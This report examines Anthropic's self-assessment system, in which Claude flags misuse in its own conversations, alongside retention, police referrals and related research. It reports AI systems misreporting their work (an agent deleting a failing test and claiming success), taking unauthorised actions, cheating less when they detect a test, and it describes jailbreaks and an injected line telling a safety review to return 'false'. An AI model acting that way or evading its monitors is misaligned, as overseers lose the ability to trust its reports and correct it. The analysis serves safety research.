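Reviewers can read a flagged conversation only if somebody has kept it. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5, although some business customers have agreements under which it keeps nothing. Thirty days is enough to show a pattern in an account that misuses Claude every day. But in a romance scam that takes months, the conversations in which the scammer made contact may be gone by the time the victim loses any money.

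Retention also exposes conversations to people outside Anthropic. According to the Transparency Hub, law enforcement agencies and governments request data from Anthropic, which may include the content of conversations or only account records. Anthropic reports on these requests twice a year.

According to its support pages, Anthropic will not disclose customers' information to a government without valid legal process, except in emergencies. Dellinger (2026) explains in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that the exception applies when the company believes that somebody faces imminent physical harm or death and that prompt disclosure may prevent it.

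### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep their data. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives these customers automated monitoring while the records stay in their own cloud.

TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described the plan on 2 September and reported that Anthropic cited "substantial evidence" of AI misuse to justify analysing some of the data. Kovacs and Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that the public beta followed in late November.

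Anthropic hasn't said whether self-assessment is part of this system. Phoenix's account suggests it isn't, since self-assessment doesn't run on traffic from customers with zero-retention agreements, the customers the beta is for. But there is no obvious technical obstacle to including it. Claude could write its assessment while the conversation is still in the cache, and the system could send the result to the customer's cloud with everything else. Anthropic may have excluded these customers from self-assessment because it had nowhere to store the flags. If so, that reason would no longer apply under the beta.

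The arrangement works best when the misuse comes from an honest customer's employee or from someone using a stolen access key, because the customer wants to find the misuse and has the authority to stop it. It works badly when the customer is the offender. If the company behind the 100,000 child abuse violations had known about them and tolerated them, sending it the alerts would have achieved nothing. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic checks who may join.

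With the records in their own cloud, customers can also run another detector on the same conversations and compare the results. This gives them the independent verification that O'Shei says compliance staff lack when a company relies entirely on a provider's self-assessment.

### Reports to the police

In the late summer and autumn of 2026, news outlets reported several cases in which Anthropic had passed a user's conversation to the police. In August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reconstructs the case from local reporting. The man wrote on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. He told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police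 had neither arrested nor charged him.

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude she was going to shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to Dellinger, an automated system flagged the messages, people at Anthropic read them, and the company alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, as *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. She faces a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

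Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware report that counted the Florida case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* describes another case, made public in December, in which a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters while talking to Claude. Anthropic gave his messages and data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him but found no dangerous materials.

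None of these accounts connects the referrals with self-assessment. The reports on Florida mention only automated monitoring, which could describe several of Anthropic's systems. Self-assessment mainly looks for harmful requests, and a person who writes a threat in what she regards as a diary may not be asking Claude for anything. The cases still matter to anyone worried about self-assessment because they show how severe the consequences of an automated flag can be once a person at Anthropic takes it seriously.

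The outcomes don't show that Anthropic overreacted. It had no way of knowing whether the man in San Francisco was joking, and a threat can be serious even if a search finds no weapon. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do without specifying who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat has to be, though he doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet. The San Francisco case shows why speed matters, because almost four days passed between the threat and the call to the police, a long time under a rule meant for imminent harm.

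## Whether a model can be trusted to judge its own conversations

Claude took part in the conversations it flags for reviewers. A jailbreak that got Claude to help with something harmful might also get it to report that nothing was wrong. Claude might judge a response too leniently because it wrote it. A future model that deliberately deceived people could also lie in its report. Anthropic has a good answer to the jailbreak problem, a partial answer to leniency, and very little so far against deliberate lying.

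### Jailbreaks that could work twice

O'Shei raised the jailbreak problem two weeks after Anthropic published the method. He argues that small moderation models may understand less, but they are isolated from whatever prompt or fictional persona got the main model to cooperate. He sees a circular dependency when the same model reviews the exchange right afterwards, because the method then works only if reflection breaks the attacker's framing.

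*LLM Self Defense* (2023) tests a filter in which a language model sees only a response and judges whether it contains harmful content. The filter can be a second copy of the model that wrote the response. Because it never sees the user's message, a cover story in that message can't influence it, and the paper reports that it caught virtually all harmful responses. But some harmful responses look innocent on their own. A text message about a parcel and a small redelivery fee could come from a real courier, and only the user's request reveals the scam.

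*Self-Guard* (2023), which Zhang and colleagues cite as earlier work, did without this isolation. The researchers trained a model to review each of its responses and tag it "harmful" or "harmless" before the user received it. They report that this protected the model against jailbreaks without making it worse at other tasks. Claude's self-assessment is a close descendant of this method, with two main differences: Claude writes its verdict after the user has the response, and the verdict goes to Anthropic's staff instead of a filter.

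A separate classifier that reads the whole conversation is only partly isolated from a jailbreak, because it reads the jailbreak too. But the attacker adjusted the wording until it worked on Claude, and the same wording may not work on a different model.

### Recognising an attack and resisting it

Some jailbreaks don't hide the harm and only push the model into complying, for example by getting it to start its answer with "Sure, here is". Claude has a good chance of flagging these, because assessing the conversation is a different task from answering the request, and Claude can read the harmful answer when it does so. Other jailbreaks hide the harm, for example by splitting a request into innocent pieces. If Claude answered because it didn't see what the pieces added up to, it may also miss this during the assessment, unless the finished answer makes the purpose obvious.

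*Why Not Act on What You Know?* compared how often a model recognises jailbreaks with how often it resists them. The researchers took 500 jailbreak prompts, produced by a method that rewords a harmful request and embeds it in an innocent-looking task. When they asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to judge the prompts, it identified 84% of them correctly. When they simply sent it the prompts, it resisted 8%. So the model obeyed at least 380 prompts that it could recognise as jailbreaks.

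Claude shows a similar gap. In Anthropic's blocking test, it probably flagged at least 16 of the 19 attacks that had succeeded. But those attackers were presumably trying to get help with a task, not to keep the assessment from reporting misuse.

Phoenix (凤凰网) reports that in many of the conversations Anthropic uses for fine-tuning, Claude goes along with the harmful request, so that it can learn that its own agreement doesn't mean the request was acceptable.

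### When a model misses what it was willing to answer

Without such training, self-judgement can be a poor safeguard. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on requests in Bangla, written in Bangla script, in Latin letters, or mixed with other languages. The models rated 2,049 requests on a scale from safe to severe and, separately, answered the 1,351 unsafe ones. The researchers then calculated how often each model would have helped with a harmful request if it had refused everything it had itself rated harmful or severe.

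The self-check reduced harmful compliance only slightly. For requests in Bangla script, the average rate fell from 35.8% to 30.2%, and the drop was about as small for the other two forms. The models had rated 47% of the unsafe requests in Bangla script as safe, and 63% of those in Latin letters. All six models rated a request for help disposing of a corpse as unsafe in Bangla script, but five rated it safe when some of its words were in another language.

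The published numbers support O'Shei's worry. In Bangla script, the models gave about 60% of the severe requests a rating that would have blocked them. That is at least 29% of the severe and merely harmful requests combined, even if they had blocked none of the merely harmful ones. Yet the self-check stopped only 16% of the requests that the models had helped with (5.6 of 35.8 percentage points). The models were therefore worse at recognising harm in the requests they were willing to answer. If Claude has the same tendency, its recall will be lowest in conversations where it gave users what they wanted.

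Separate guard models did better at stopping harm. Two of the three tested, PolyGuard and IndicGuard, reduced harmful compliance to between 16.5% and 22.6%. But they also blocked up to 63% of requests that were offensive but not dangerous and should have been answered, so part of their advantage came from being stricter.

Kabir and colleagues' experiment differs from self-assessment in ways that mostly favour Claude. The six models had no training for the task and rated the request alone, before there was an answer to read. None was as capable as Fable 5. The only Anthropic model among them, Claude Haiku 4.5, helped with 24.3% of harmful requests in Bangla script without the self-check and 21.8% with it. Results from the researchers' own classifier suggest that training matters more than size here. It has only 237 million parameters, but after training on requests in all three forms it rated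 at most 1% of the unsafe ones as safe. The test requests came from the same collections as the training requests, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

### Can a model tell that somebody manipulated it?

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied a more direct attack. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. They tested this on ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,085 harmful requests. Then they asked each model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

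When the prefill had changed whether a model refused, the models claimed on average to have meant 25.3% of the manipulated responses. Qwen3 14B was the best at telling its own responses from manipulated ones, but it still claimed to have meant 12.7% of the manipulated ones. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, Qwen3 14B nearly always said no, whether or not anyone had.

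Anthropic asks Claude whether a conversation contains harmful content, such as ransomware, not whether Claude meant to write it. A model can stand by a response and still correctly report it as harmful, so the 25.3% doesn't estimate what self-assessment would miss. Two other results in the paper are more relevant.

A model may recognise its harmful answers partly through the same mechanism that makes it refuse. Earlier research had found that refusals in many models depend on a single direction, a particular pattern in the activations. Nguyen and colleagues altered six models so that they could no longer produce this pattern. The models then claimed manipulated responses about as often as their own, so they could no longer tell the two apart. Removing a random pattern also weakened recognition in some models, so the refusal pattern isn't the whole explanation. A jailbreak that suppresses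 the refusal mechanism could also weaken the model's later judgement, even if the harm is obvious.

The other concerns the side effects of training. The researchers trained nine models to answer the follow-up question correctly. All the models with at least 8 billion parameters got better at it, but most of the nine also became easier to attack. In the worst case, the success rate of prefill attacks on Gemma 3 27B rose by 28.6 percentage points. This happened even when only the follow-up answer counted towards the loss, which is how Anthropic fine-tunes Claude for self-assessment. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is probably because the same weights process the manipulated response and produce the verdict on it, so training on the verdict also changes how the model continues the response.

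This is the best evidence that loss masking may not be enough to keep assessment training from affecting Claude's answers. It doesn't show that Claude has become easier to jailbreak. The models tested were much smaller than Claude, the researchers trained a small add-on rather than all the weights, and Anthropic presumably trains Claude to refuse at the same time. Anthropic could check by trying to jailbreak versions of Claude with and without the assessment training, but Phoenix mentions no such comparison.

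Nguyen and colleagues recommend that an independent guardrail always screen a model's output where harm is possible. Anthropic's real-time classifiers do this for some kinds of misuse. For fraud and many other kinds, Claude's own verdict may be the only automated judgement of a conversation.

### Attacks aimed at the assessment

An attacker could also try to influence the assessment directly, for example by writing near the top of a conversation that Anthropic has approved the session and that any later safety review should return "false". Attackers aren't told when a conversation is flagged, so they would struggle to refine the line. They could try the same trick on any other language model that reads the conversation, but a probe would be harder to fool this way because it doesn't follow instructions.

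Anthropic could get Claude to ignore such lines by adding them to training conversations after the teacher has judged the originals, and keeping the teacher's verdicts as the correct answers.

O’Shei expects companies to combine two kinds of check. Capable models would review their own conversations for subtle misuse spread over several turns, while fixed controls would set limits the model can't override. For example, a company could stop a programming agent from connecting to any server outside an approved list. That limit would hold even if someone deceived or jailbroke the agent.

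### Leniency towards its own responses

Phoenix reports that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge another weakness, which is that a model tends to be lenient when judging what it has just done. The article doesn't say how large the effect is.

There are two good reasons to expect Claude to judge its own conversations somewhat leniently. First, a language model writes text that fits what came before, and an admission of wrongdoing fits badly after the model has cheerfully offered the finished script. Second, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models, while being tested without their cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. A model that found an excuse for an action while carrying it out could easily accept the same excuse when judging it.

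Most of the assessment concerns the user, which limits how much Claude's leniency towards itself could distort it. Claude has no obvious reason to protect a stranger who asked for ransomware. But if Claude flags a request it has just fulfilled, it implies that it shouldn't have helped, so leniency towards itself could make it lenient towards the user as well.

The published recall could hide this. Suppose Claude refuses 600 of 1,000 harmful conversations and helps in the other 400. If it flags 90% of the refusals and 60% of the rest, it flags 540 and 240, or 78% overall, which matches Anthropic's figure. But it would miss two in five of the cases where the user obtained something harmful. Phoenix doesn't report recall separately for refusals and compliance, although Anthropic must have the data, since every flagged assessment records whether Claude refused or complied.

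If Claude flagged a smaller share of misuse when it had complied than when it had refused, that wouldn't prove it was lenient towards itself, because it is more likely to refuse blatant requests, which are also easier to flag. To test for leniency, Anthropic could have Claude assess the same conversations twice, once as its own in the usual format and once as transcripts of another assistant's conversations. If Claude flagged more of the transcripts, the difference would measure how much it favours itself.

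### Why training has to reward honest reports

Whether models admit their failures seems to depend heavily on whether training rewards it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied this with an arithmetic puzzle that requires a model to combine four numbers to reach a target. They took a small open model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, that had already learned to say when an attempt had failed, and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times with different random seeds.

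The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzle, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, the researchers saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random sampling. The ten versions admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

A further experiment shows that a clear rule can prevent this. The researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined when to say it, how often the model said it varied from 0% to 90% between training runs. When a marker in the prompt determined it, the model followed this rule perfectly in all 20 runs halfway through training, and still did in 19 of them at the end.

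Anthropic rewards Claude for reporting correctly whether it refused, so the refusal field should stay accurate from one model to the next. But Phoenix lists nothing in the reward about mistakes that Claude makes unprompted. If larger models behave like the small ones in the experiment, one Claude model might report its own unauthorised actions often and its successor hardly ever, even if both detected misuse equally well. Feng and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and these still varied widely in how often they admitted failure, though their success rates also varied more. Anthropic would have to measure this kind of reporting separately for every new model.

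In everyday use, models sometimes misreport their work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study for the research organisation Transluce, Selena Zhang examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of software tests to a new format, deleted a test it couldn't get to work and then said it had converted them all. The user had asked for nothing harmful, so a report on the user's request could be accurate and still omit what the agent did.

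### A model that lies in its report

Misuse detection works partly because the person under suspicion and the model writing the report have different interests, but when the misconduct is the model's own, the model is reporting on itself. Phoenix lists this among the method's limits. Self-assessment can't yet reliably supervise an AI that works against its users or developers, and a model that could deceive people in its answers could also lie in its report. The other Phoenix article attributes to Anthropic a word it translates as 串供, which means suspects agreeing on a story before questioning.

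Claude has reported some of its unauthorised actions in practice, which shows that it can flag its own conduct. But there's no sign that it was trying to hide those actions, so its reports provide little evidence about whether a model would flag actions it was trying to hide.

The way Anthropic trains self-assessment could make concealment worse. Suppose Claude is repairing a shop's payment software, deliberately adds a subtle flaw, and describes the change as routine tidying. If the teacher model misses the flaw, training would penalise Claude for reporting it honestly, as it does when the teacher misses other kinds of misuse. A strong teacher can usually recognise ordinary misuse because the harmful request is in the text, but hidden misconduct may be recognisable only to the model that committed it.

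Testing is also harder, because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt also stated that the environment measured agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only lowered the previous version's rate from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). In other tasks, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers used in its code, which at first led peralice to think the grading software had made a mistake. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a test Claude can recognise might make its reports look more honest than they are.

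Claude learns from the assessment instruction that someone is evaluating the conversation. The instruction arrives after Claude has responded, so it can affect only Claude's assessment of the response, not the response itself.

### Training a separate honest reviewer

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to self-assessment in research on hidden misconduct. The method gives a model a second, "honest" persona, stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers the user. It then switches on, and the persona reviews the response and gives a verdict of pass or fail. As with self-assessment, the user never sees the review, and the system removes it before the next turn.

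To train the persona, the researchers needed examples of misconduct for which they knew the right answer. They gave a model the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that nudged it towards a fault, such as flattering a user who had asked for an honest opinion of an essay. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two responses before writing the review that the persona would learn from, so it could identify faults that someone reading only one response might miss. Anthropic could similarly give its teacher model information that isn't in the conversation.

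The test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, that other researchers had trained to misbehave and to deny it. The model had learned to exploit invented quirks in the system that scored its answers. For example, it mentioned countries' populations where they were irrelevant because this earned a higher score. An outside reader could not know about these quirks. The table shows how well different reviewers detected the behaviour.

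| Reviewer | Misbehaviour flagged | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The misbehaving model, without the persona | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Honest persona, rereading the conversation | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Honest persona, reusing the cache, trained on the ordinary model's responses | 78.0% | 8.5% |
| Honest persona, reusing the cache, trained on the misbehaving model's responses | 96.6% | 22.0% |

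The zero in the top row is expected from a dishonest model assessing itself. The persona did far better than the outside reviewer, and in its written reviews it often named the specific quirk the model had exploited. So the model's weights contained the information, and the right training could bring it out.

Self-assessment needs little extra compute because it reuses the cache, but both versions that did so performed worse overall. An error rate of 22% on clean responses would overwhelm Anthropic's reviewers with false alarms, and even the best version's 4.7% is almost five times the false-positive rate at which Anthropic reports its misuse results. Rereading each conversation would use up much of the compute saved by the cache. Anthropic could limit this by applying a persona of this kind only to a sample of conversations, or to agents with access to important systems.

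An adapter would also avoid the side effect that Nguyen and colleagues found. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it can't make the model easier to jailbreak.

Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several wordings of the review instruction, so the exact figures are uncertain. The misbehaving model had learned to deny its conduct when questioned, but had never faced this persona in training. A model rewarded in training for evading the persona might learn to leave fewer traces of its misconduct.

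Other research gives less reason to think a model knows itself well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine tests, such as whether they would lie under pressure. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no relationship, the models' direct predictions scored 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the same models' answers about how "capable AI agents in general" would behave predicted the results just as well, at 0.28. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting what was specific to themselves.

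The two findings are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without special training to forecast future behaviour, while the honest persona had special training and was reviewing a response the model had already written. Claude is in a similar position to the persona when it writes its assessment, but Anthropic trains it to recognise users' misuse, not its own hidden faults. Its advantage over an outside detector probably comes more from its ability and the cached conversation than from any special insight into why it answered as it did.

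Researchers who study AI control, the problem of keeping AI systems safe even if they are untrustworthy, generally look for checks that don't depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic could test how much self-assessment would add to such checks with an experiment like the one on Llama. It could train a research copy of Claude to misbehave in a harmless, invented way and to deny it, then give the copy the usual assessment training and measure what share of its own violations it reports. A low share would show that Claude's reports can't be relied on as evidence of its own good conduct, but a high share would be only weak reassurance about a model that had learned to deceive without being taught.
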